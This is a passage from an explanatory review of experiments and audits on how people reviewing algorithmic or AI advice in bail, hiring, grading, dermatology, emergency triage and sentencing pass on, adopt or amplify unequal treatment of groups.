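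The researchers think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, which fits the idea that the scandal caused the distrust of algorithms. This is weaker evidence that the scandal reversed the effect of the teacher's name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that the civil servants may just have wanted to look unprejudiced, because the survey panel was linked to their own government. The civil servants were also older than the earlier participants and mostly men.

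### Advice that raises or lowers a risk

A risk score can raise or lower a person's estimate of risk, so its advice sometimes fits a stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used this in an experiment on bail decisions. In June 2018 they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the data of 554 who passed their checks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $2.

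A randomly chosen group also saw the prediction of a machine-learning model, which Green and Chen had trained on the age, alleged offence and criminal history of past defendants. The model didn't use race, but the profiles gave it. Since another group judged the same defendants without the model, the researchers could measure how far the score moved people's estimates for each defendant:

$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

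Here $c$ is the average estimate without the score, $t$ is the average with it, and $r$ is the score. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and an influence of 1 means they adopted it completely.

When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Suppose people's unaided estimate of a defendant's risk is 30 percent and the model's score is 40 percent. The average estimate would then rise to 36.8 percent if the defendant is Black and 35.4 percent if the defendant is white.

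When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. Selective adherence predicts this difference, and unlike the Dutch studies, this one measured a baseline. But the difference is modest, and it is not statistically significant when defendants are compared (p = .08), although it clearly is when each estimate is treated as separate evidence. If people were following stereotypes, they should also have accepted lower scores more readily for white defendants, and they didn't.

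Green and Chen used real defendants, so race was not assigned at random, and the Black defendants had more previous arrests and convictions on average. The researchers adjusted for criminal history and still found that an unfavourable score had more influence when the defendant was Black. It also had more influence when the defendant had more previous convictions. The score already reflected those convictions, so participants who reacted to them were counting them twice.

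In another result, participants who saw a score went above it in 30 percent of their estimates for Black defendants and 22 percent of those for white defendants. Double counting may explain this entire gap, because race was no longer significantly related to whether participants went above the score after the researchers adjusted for age, offence and criminal history. A reviewer can therefore make a tool's results more unequal without considering race, by giving extra weight to a fact that the tool has already used.

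Other figures in the paper suggest that "disparate interactions" are not amplification. Green and Chen also counted false positives, which are defendants whom people rated as high-risk but who did nothing wrong after release. Participants without the score had more false positives than the model did. Seeing the score moved participants about 39 percent of the way towards the model's rate, and this share was nearly the same for Black and white defendants. When the rates for both groups move by the same share, the gap between them must end up between the unaided people's gap and the model's. For example, if unaided people had a gap of 10 points and the model had a gap of 5, people who saw the score would have a gap of about 8. Participants who saw the score still had a large gap. They rated as high-risk 18.3 percent of the Black defendants who did nothing wrong after release, and 9.0 percent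 of the white ones.

Advice can also fit what a reviewer already thinks without involving a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers had learned from interviews with officers which place the police would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers usually leave by motorway, for instance, so a position near the motorway matched professional judgment.

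Officers trusted the matching recommendations more, at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.7 to 5.0 for the others. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Even the conflicting advice scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate a difference of about half a point when they say that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think. They call the pattern confirmation bias, but it could equally be good sense, because an officer with good grounds for expecting robbers on the motorway should doubt a recommendation to look elsewhere.

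The paper also warns that officers won't correct an AI system whose errors match their prejudices. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it, because it varied escape routes and never the suspect's group. The researchers also left officers who received no AI recommendation out of the analysis, so they couldn't distinguish officers whom the AI persuaded to go to the motorway from those who would have gone anyway.

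### Preferences and advice together

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that included decisions made without AI, using professionals who had money at stake. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. To represent job performance, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To represent repaying a debt, they received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much of the proceeds to send back to the lender.

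In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the same two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Hiring professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums, and bankers received what an applicant they chose had paid back. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a "fair" AI and a third saw grades from a "generic" one. Both AIs were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The generic AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair AI didn't have those two inputs.

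The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning didn't make people follow the generic AI any less than the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. (The researchers had trained the models on these same applicants, so the advice was probably better than it would be for strangers.)

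Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. People made little use of good advice, but the experiment can't show that they discounted it because it came from a machine, since no group received the same grades from a human adviser.

The advice had only a weak influence, but it changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians. The preference for men is adoption, because the generic AI favoured men and the professionals working alone did not. But since they followed the AI so loosely, their choices probably favoured men less than its own ranking did. If so, their oversight would technically count as correction, although they achieved it mainly by ignoring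 good and bad advice alike.

The results for nationality were different. The professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and the fair AI didn't reduce the overall bias in favour of Germans.

Before making their choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. These stated preferences predicted their choices equally strongly whether they worked alone, with the fair AI or with the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues say this eases Khan's concern that a fair tool could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. But it is a weak test of Khan's argument, because the professionals barely used the tools and so could hardly have used them to discriminate.

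The generic AI shifted the choices of people who preferred men and people who preferred women by about the same amount. Under selective adherence, people who preferred men would have followed the AI while people who preferred women ignored it, and the two groups' choices would have moved further apart.

The paper concludes, more strongly, that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. Both statements can be true without selective adherence. Suppose one professional, working alone, picks the man in 55 percent of mixed pairs, another picks him in 45 percent, and an AI that always recommends the man raises both rates by 5 points, to 60 and 50 percent. The professional who prefers men agrees with the AI more often, but the AI had the same effect on both. As with the Dane County judges, agreement with advice is a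 poor measure of its influence.

A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington found much heavier reliance on AI. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models used for workplace questions, reports that people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, so this is a clear case of people adopting the AI's bias rather than acting more freely on one they already showed. However, 90 percent is the highest figure, so it is weak evidence of how the typical participant behaved.

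### Deference without prejudice

A reviewer can pass on an unfair result without caring who it affects. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (June 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark that was obviously wrong. Each teacher saw one student's five answers and a list of which were correct. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10, but the student deserved an 8 in the harsh version, with four correct answers, and a 2 in the lenient version, with only one.

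The researchers randomly attributed the mark either to a colleague or to an AI grading system. They had chosen the marks themselves, after checking with ChatGPT-4o that an AI could plausibly make such errors, so the experiment tested the effect of the label rather than a particular system. The teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one, which they call the grading fairness gap.

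| Proposed mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (5, deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them than when they thought a colleague had. They left 0.30 marks more of the error uncorrected, an increase of 22 percent. This estimate adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county; the raw averages differ by only 0.20 marks, or about 14 percent. For lenient marks the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is very imprecise. Its plausible range, from −0.63 to +0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues found better evidence for an asymmetry when they analysed harsh and lenient marks together, as the label's effect differed significantly between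 the two.

The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than these results support, because the teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions. That finding also makes it hard to accept Goulas and colleagues' explanation that teachers let harsh AI marks stand largely because they saw the AI as competent. The statistics behind this explanation use ratings that teachers gave after they had marked the work.

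The experiment can't reveal prejudice, because the researchers never varied the student's identity. They call the effect "source-based deference", which is fair, because teachers gave more weight to a severe judgment from an AI than to one from a colleague, and they had no reason to stereotype the student.

Deference can still produce a disparity if the AI's errors affect one group more than another. Suppose an AI grades 30 percent of minority students and 10 percent of majority students 3 marks too low, and grades everyone else correctly. Without review, minority students lose 0.9 marks on average and majority students lose 0.3, a disparity of 0.6. If teachers leave about 1.7 of each 3 missing marks uncorrected, as the adjusted result suggests, their review removes nearly half of this disparity. About 0.34 marks remain, even though the teachers treated every student alike.

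A teacher might correct an AI's harsh marks less often for some students than for others. The registered trial *Teacher Biases and AI* can test whether teachers do this or defer to the AI equally for all students. It randomly varies the name on a student's work and whether the teacher gets no help, an ordinary chatbot, or an AI assistant designed to be fair or harsh. If harsh advice lowers marks more for some names than for others, teachers are following it selectively.

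### Automation bias or selective adherence?

Deference varies too much between these experiments for automation bias to be a fixed human tendency. Only about one in nine members of the Dutch public followed a score that a written evaluation contradicted, whereas participants at the University of Washington sometimes followed the AI's recommendations nine times out of ten. Part of the difference is probably due to the evidence reviewers had. The Dutch participants had a specific reason to reject the score, while the Washington participants, who chose equally between groups without the AI, may have had little other basis for a decision. Evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them and still corrected only part of the error.

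Experience with AI may matter too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the classic evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with reliable automation. They expected officials to defer more as they got used to good AI systems. Their surveys date from 2020 and 2021. By the time of the Greek experiment, nearly half of the teachers used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to prepare lessons, and the AI label had its clearest effect on younger teachers and those confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing these subgroups, but the pattern is consistent with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's prediction.

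The evidence for selective adherence to algorithms comes mostly from Green and Chen, whose participants were online workers rather than judges. The best evidence against it comes from the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but they used the advice so little that a weak tendency to follow it selectively would have been hard to detect. Adoption has broader support and requires no prejudice in the reviewer, while none of the experiments clearly shows amplification.

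| Experiment | Pattern it supports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, public | Weak selective adherence, mostly to human advice | Fixed prejudice would look the same |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, civil servants | None of the three; the gap ran the other way | The scandal, or a wish to look unprejudiced |
| Green and Chen | Selective adherence when the score raised the risk | Race not assigned at random; no such effect when the score lowered it |
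| Selten and colleagues | Trust in advice that fits professional judgment | No stereotype tested |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Adoption for gender with the generic AI; pass-through for nationality with the fair AI | Very low use of the advice |
| University of Washington | Adoption | The 90 percent is a maximum |
| Goulas and colleagues | Deference, which becomes adoption if the AI's errors fall unevenly | Student's group not varied |

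## What happens to unequal treatment when clinicians use AI?

The three-way comparison works better in medicine than in lending or hiring because a photograph of a rash has a correct diagnosis. Researchers can count how often doctors alone, the tool alone, and doctors using the tool reach that diagnosis for patients with light skin and for patients with dark skin. The disparity is the difference in accuracy between the two groups when they have the same diseases.

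A gap like that can have causes other than prejudice. A doctor may miss Lyme disease in a Black patient because every picture in the textbook showed the rash on white skin, or because a program suggested a different diagnosis. The patient is worse off either way, but a hospital that mistakes ignorance or bad software for prejudice will try to fix the wrong problem.

### Skin disease in light and dark skin

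*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) came closer to demonstrating amplification than any of the experiments on teachers, defendants or job applicants. Its participants were 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, along with some trainees and other physicians, from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs of skin diseases without any medical history and typed up to three diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. If the tool's suggestion differed, the website displayed it, and the doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or put it at the top. The website then revealed the correct diagnosis, so doctors could learn how far to trust the tool.

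The tool was an image classifier, a neural network that Groh and colleagues had trained on about 31,000 photographs. On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, it was right for 58 percent of the images of dark skin and 56 percent of the images of light skin. ("Dark" means the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin.)

Without the tool, the primary care doctors' leading diagnosis was right 13 percent of the time on those eight diseases, and the dermatologists' 27 percent. Both groups were less accurate when the patient had dark skin, by about 3 percentage points for primary care doctors and 5 for dermatologists. With the tool, accuracy rose to 22 percent for the primary care doctors and 36 percent for the dermatologists.

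But the tool also widened the primary care doctors' gap from 3 points to about 8. The tool's own gap was 2 points in the opposite direction. This is amplification because the joint gap is larger than either the doctors' or the tool's alone. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening for dermatologists. The estimated change was about 1 point wider for the leading diagnosis, and about 3 points narrower if any diagnosis on the doctor's list counts.

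Patients with dark skin still gained from the tool. If about a third of the photographs showed dark skin, primary care doctors' accuracy rose from roughly 14 to 25 percent for light skin and from roughly 11 to 17 percent for dark skin. A clinic that withdrew the tool to restore the smaller gap would give both groups less accurate diagnoses. Groh and colleagues do not say how to weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss in equality. The answer surely depends on what else the clinic could do, such as training its doctors.

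A tool that is equally accurate for everybody can still help some patients less. Groh and colleagues suggest this happens because the tool prompts doctors to consider diagnoses they can't rule out, and primary care doctors know less about what to rule out in dark skin. The classic sign of Lyme disease, for instance, is a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but on darker skin it may look brown, black, purple or off-white. A doctor who has only seen the red version could accept a bad suggestion or reject a good one.

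The results point towards doctors rejecting good suggestions. The gap also widened by 5 points when Groh and colleagues counted any correct diagnosis on the list, including a suggestion the doctor had added. Bad suggestions can't have caused this, because adding a wrong diagnosis doesn't remove the right one. Either primary care doctors turned down more correct suggestions for dark skin, or the tool's correct answers for dark skin more often repeated what the doctors had already written. Someone could use the public data to check which explanation is right.

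If doctors did reject more good suggestions for dark skin, the numbers would look the same as those for a recruiter who confirms fewer of the minority candidates a fair tool recommends, but the cause seems to be different. Two-thirds of the primary care doctors said they hadn't received enough training in diagnosing patients with darker skin, compared with one-third of the dermatologists. Primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

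The primary care doctors said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist about 4 percentage points more often, so they also seem to have had some idea of their limits. In a real clinic, those referrals might make up for some of the missed diagnoses. But for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and sometimes fatal cancer, both kinds of doctor were less likely to order a biopsy if the patient had dark skin.

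The increase in the gap is unlikely to be due to chance for the leading diagnosis (p = .008), but the evidence is much weaker for the full list (p = .048). Doctors examining a patient in person can ask questions and adjust the light, so the gap may be a different size in a clinic.

### A more accurate tool

Groh and colleagues also simulated a better tool by replacing 65 percent of the same classifier's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy across all the photographs from 47 to 84 percent. They then randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary tool or the improved one. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Groh co-wrote, reports that the improved tool narrowed the primary care doctors' gap instead of widening it.

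Khan's model predicts the reverse for patients near the cutoffs. Unlike Khan's lender, a doctor who doesn't know what Lyme disease looks like on dark skin applies no fixed penalty to the group, and a good tool can supply the missing knowledge. The doctors in the experiment also relied more on the better tool. On images where both versions gave the same answer, primary care doctors changed their diagnoses 54 percent of the time with the ordinary tool and 61 percent with the improved one, presumably because they had seen how often the improved tool was right.

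Xu and colleagues ran experiments with 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public. The doctors again diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, while the public judged whether moles were cancerous. Both groups used image classifiers the researchers had built, and some participants also saw explanations written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table gives the percentage-point gaps in accuracy between light and dark skin, alongside the result for Groh's ordinary tool.

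| Participants | Alone | Tool alone | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, primary care doctors | 3 | 2, favouring dark skin | about 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, primary care doctors | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, public | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

In both of Xu's results, people using the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone, but this may not mean that they corrected its bias. The gaps for the tools alone describe how the classifiers performed in general. The experiments used photographs chosen to fix how often the AI would be right and balanced by skin tone, so the advice participants saw was probably more even than those gaps suggest. If the advice was perfectly even, the doctors' gap with the tool fell between their own original gap and the tool's gap of zero, so part of their own gap remained.

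The improvement among doctors is also uncertain. Their gap was not statistically significant either without the tool (p = .069) or with it (p = .25), and the 1.7-point fall is small relative to the uncertainty in both. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news article about the study (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), reports that the tool reduced disparities based on skin tone. That is a reasonable but still uncertain reading of the results for the public. For the doctors, the study mainly shows that a fairly accurate tool did not widen the gap, whereas Groh's ordinary tool did.

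Xu and colleagues conclude from the two studies that a tool's accuracy determines whether it makes care more equal. They may be right, but the studies also differ in their doctors, diseases and photographs, so the randomized comparison between Groh's two tools is better evidence.

A tool that diagnoses everyone equally well may still recommend worse treatment for some patients. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management*, published in April 2026, tested AI systems without a doctor. It found that an assistant that asks about the patient's history as well as examining the image diagnosed equally well across skin tones, but gave worse advice on managing the disease in patients with darker skin. A doctor who had checked only the tool's diagnoses would not know about this difference.

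### When bad advice misleads a good doctor

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong AI advice made the public much less accurate but hardly affected the primary care doctors, whom they describe as resilient. The doctors had few correct answers to lose, because their leading diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time before they saw any advice. Groh's results help to distinguish resisting wrong advice from having few correct answers to lose. Doctors in that study replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2 percent of cases where the tool was wrong. When all their own diagnoses were wrong too, primary care doctors put the tool's wrong suggestion at the top 14 percent of the time.

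Clinicians who are more accurate to begin with can lose more accuracy when they use AI. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to assess patients with acute respiratory failure, using written descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half of them also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

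| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

Without AI, clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised this slightly, while the biased model lowered it by 11 points, or by 9 when it gave explanations. That smaller drop could easily be due to chance, because the plausible effect of explanations ranges from 3 points worse to 7 points better.

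The explanations should have made the biased models' mistakes obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how these explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of old age and possibly frailty, but it doesn't indicate whether a patient has pneumonia. Perhaps clinicians glanced at the highlighted area and assumed that the model had found something there. A highlight only shows which area the model relied on, so clinicians still have to judge whether that area is relevant.

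"Biased" here means that the model made systematic errors. The results give overall accuracy and don't measure the gap between groups of patients, but such errors could create one. If a model were biased only for patients over 80, and clinicians otherwise did equally well with both age groups, the figures in the table would imply an accuracy of 76 percent for younger patients and 62 percent for older ones, a gap of 14 points. With explanations, the gap would still be over 13 points, because explanations slightly improve accuracy with both the biased and the normal model.

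Fixing the model would prevent this kind of disparity, but asking clinicians about their attitudes or replacing them with less prejudiced colleagues wouldn't. In Groh's experiment, by contrast, the model was already fair, and the doctors' lack of knowledge was probably the problem.

### Police or medical help

Deference can also introduce a racial disparity where clinicians had shown none. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found this in an online experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Between May and December 2021, they recruited 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions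 were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

The researchers randomly described each man as African-American or Caucasian, and either mentioned that he was Muslim or left out his religion. About a fifth of the participants worked without AI. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One version recommended calling the police equally often for all groups. Adam and colleagues had trained the other, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to recommend this much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

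The wording of the model's output also varied. Some participants saw a prescriptive recommendation to call the police or send medical help. Others saw a descriptive flag when the model detected a risk of violence, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio above 1 means participants called the police more often for African-American men than for Caucasian men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion was not mentioned.

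| Advice | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Others, African-American | Others, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Fair, prescriptive | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased, prescriptive | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Fair, descriptive | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased, descriptive | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased, prescriptive advice are statistically distinguishable from 1. If clinicians would call the police for 30 percent of white men, a ratio of 1.54 means they would call the police for about 40 percent of otherwise similar Black men.

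Without AI, the clinicians showed no disparity against African-American or Muslim men, but they adopted one from the model. Amplification would require clinicians using the model to show a larger disparity than the model itself, which is very unlikely here because participants followed the advice only part of the time. Among clinicians who saw the biased, prescriptive advice, a recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.8, which would raise a 30 percent chance to about 55 percent.

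Suppose the biased model recommended calling the police for 20 percent of white men and 70 percent of Black men, a gap of 50 points. (These rates are invented.) Suppose also that clinicians call the police 30 percent of the time when the model recommends medical help and 55 percent of the time when it recommends the police. They would then call the police for 35 percent of white men and 47.5 percent of Black men, a gap of 12.5 points, which is a quarter of the model's. Compared only with the model, the clinicians would seem to have corrected most of its bias, but Black men would have been better off if the clinicians had never seen its recommendations.

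The fair model provides a test of selective adherence that many earlier experiments lacked. If participants had been more willing to follow a recommendation to call the police when the man was Black or Muslim, even the fair model's advice should have produced a disparity. It produced none among clinicians or other participants. A further test would use a model biased against white men. Participants who simply defer to the model should show the same disparity in reverse, while prejudiced participants should resist its advice.

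Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their materials may have kept some of the participants' prejudice from showing. The summaries stated race and religion outright, and one explained that a man hadn't taken drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Participants may have noticed what the researchers were studying and answered more carefully. Subtler cues, such as a name, an accent or a photograph, might have produced a disparity even without AI.

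The descriptive flags prevented the disparity, and Adam and colleagues conclude that careful wording lets people keep their own unbiased judgment. In this experiment, though, the flags worked mostly by having little influence, so a hospital could get the same protection by not using the model. The biased flags had no detectable effect on anyone's decisions, and the fair flags had none on the decisions of people without medical expertise.

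Clinicians responded somewhat to the fair model's flags, which multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.6, while the biased model's flags had no such effect (a factor of 0.9). The two estimates are imprecise enough to overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, flags let clinicians use good advice and ignore bad advice, which would be a much better reason to prefer them. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model implied.

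The two styles also differed in how often advice appeared. Participants with prescriptive advice saw a recommendation on every call, including an explicit one to send medical help, while those with descriptive advice saw nothing unless the model raised a flag. Some of the extra influence of prescriptive advice may therefore come from telling people when not to call the police. An experiment that added "no risk of violence detected" to the unflagged calls in the descriptive group would separate this effect from the effect of wording.

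### Chest pain and GPT-4

GPT-2 is old by current standards, and the researchers had deliberately made it unfair. Goh, Bunning and colleagues used unmodified GPT-4 in a 2023 trial, reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025). They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman describing the same symptoms. In both videos, the patient was retired, had high blood pressure, and had felt tired and short of breath after a morning walk but didn't think it was a big deal.

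The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions on how urgent the case was, how great the risk was and how to treat it. After each answer they consulted GPT-4 and could then revise it. For two questions they all saw the same prepared response, and for the other two they could ask the chatbot anything.

| Patient in the video | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
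| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

Many of the gains came from the first question. At the start, only 12 percent of the physicians chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. About a quarter would have sent the patient home for a week.

Goh and colleagues conclude that AI advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias, which they describe as maintaining equitable care. But the gap in favour of the Black woman was 16 points before the advice and 15 after it. The prepared advice was identical for both patients, and the researchers had found no sign that GPT-4's suggestions changed with the patient's stated race or gender. So the AI alone probably had little or no disparity, and nearly all of the physicians' own gap remained. If the gap had favoured the other patient,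 it would be natural to call this pass-through and ask why good advice hadn't reduced it.

The cause of the gap is unclear. An earlier experiment with the same videos found bias against the Black woman, but the bias shrank when clinicians could see one another's answers. Goh and colleagues suspect that their physicians behaved differently because a researcher was watching them over a video call, much as the Dutch civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced. A different group of 25 physicians saw each patient, so one group may have been slightly better at cardiology. Because race, sex and the actor all changed together, the trial can't show which of them mattered.

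A sample of 50 is enough to show that GPT-4 helped, but it is much less informative about whether one patient benefited more than the other. The improvements were almost identical (p = .88 for a difference between them), but the other statistics that Goh and colleagues report imply that the margin of error on that difference could be as large as 13 points either way. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the advice helped only one of the two patients, but it could easily have missed a difference of 5 points, which is how much the gap widened for Groh's primary care doctors.

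The result also comes from one version of one chatbot. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

### Newer language models

Audits that test language models without a doctor cover far more cases than these trials, and some test much newer systems. They supply only one of the three measurements, but it is the one that changes with every new model.

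The largest audits don't all find the same biases. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes an analysis of more than 1.7 million AI responses to invented cases, in which the recommended care varied with the patient's race, gender, income and housing even when the medical facts were the same. The AI tools were far more likely to recommend scans such as MRIs for patients labelled as high-income. In February 2026, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* reported tests of four models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, on 50 cases in which the patient's sex should have made no difference to the initial diagnosis. All four showed stable sex biases, but the biases differed from model to model.

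In November, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. American doctors give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain treatment than white patients, and models trained on medical text might have learned to do the same. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the study found few differences within any model, and those few favoured Black patients.

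Their method may partly explain why they found so little bias. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an audit that doesn't measure this random variation can mistake it for bias. Young and Matthews point out that earlier audits rarely measured it and usually stated the patient's race outright instead of suggesting it with a name. However, their result covers only pain treatment and doesn't show that the same models treat rich and poor patients alike.

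The choice of model affected opioid dosing far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on their settings, models chose the higher dose for the same reference patient in 6 to 93 percent of responses, though some of that range may reflect differences in software and prompts. A hospital that switches supplier could therefore change its pain treatment more than any bias within a model would. A trial of how doctors use one model may also reveal little about how they would use another.

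Pain treatment would nonetheless be a good subject for the next trial, because doctors have a record of treating pain unequally, while the models look roughly even-handed. Researchers could randomly vary the race suggested by the name on a patient's file and whether the doctor sees the model's recommended dose. If doctors reduce that dose more often for Black patients, their disparity will have persisted despite the advice. If the resulting gap is larger than among doctors who saw no advice, advice from a fair model will have made their treatment more unequal.

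## What do records from courts, public agencies and recruiters show?

Most participants in these experiments knew that their answers wouldn't put anyone in jail or out of work. Court and agency records cover decisions that had such consequences. But researchers can't assign race at random in real cases, and the records lack much of the information they would need to tell who deserved which decision.

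### Outcomes that nobody sees

In August 2018, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. He might have come to court if released, but nobody can check. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistakes come to light only when the judge was lenient. An employer never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done the job, and a child protection agency may never learn what was happening in a family it didn't investigate.

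Disparity is hard to measure from these records. For bail, the relevant qualification is how a defendant would behave if released, and the records show this only for defendants who were released.

Researchers can get around this where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of Black defendants, and 12, 14 and 16 percent of those released miss court or get arrested again. If the trend continues, a judge who released 100 Black defendants out of 100 would see about 18 miss court or get arrested again and 82 do neither. The judge who releases 90 lets out about 14 of those 18, so roughly 4 of the 10 people in jail would have missed court or been arrested again, and 6 wouldn't have. Researchers can do the same calculation for white defendants, and then compare how often the judge jails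 Black and white defendants who would have behaved well.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examines a machine-learning model for bail decisions in New York City. The model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, although its training data left out race. That difference accounts for 77 percent of the raw gap in its recommendations, which implies a raw gap of about 10 points.

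The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge, and it doesn't work where some judges get different kinds of cases than others. Checking whether judges treated people with the same risk score differently is simpler, but it can miss unfairness. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a Black defendant may be less dangerous than a white defendant with the same score, and a judge who treats them identically is then being unfair.

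### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia's courts began using a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no convictions for violence. A probation officer or prosecutor worked out the score with a checklist. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. If the total was below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended "diversion", meaning probation or a shorter term in jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

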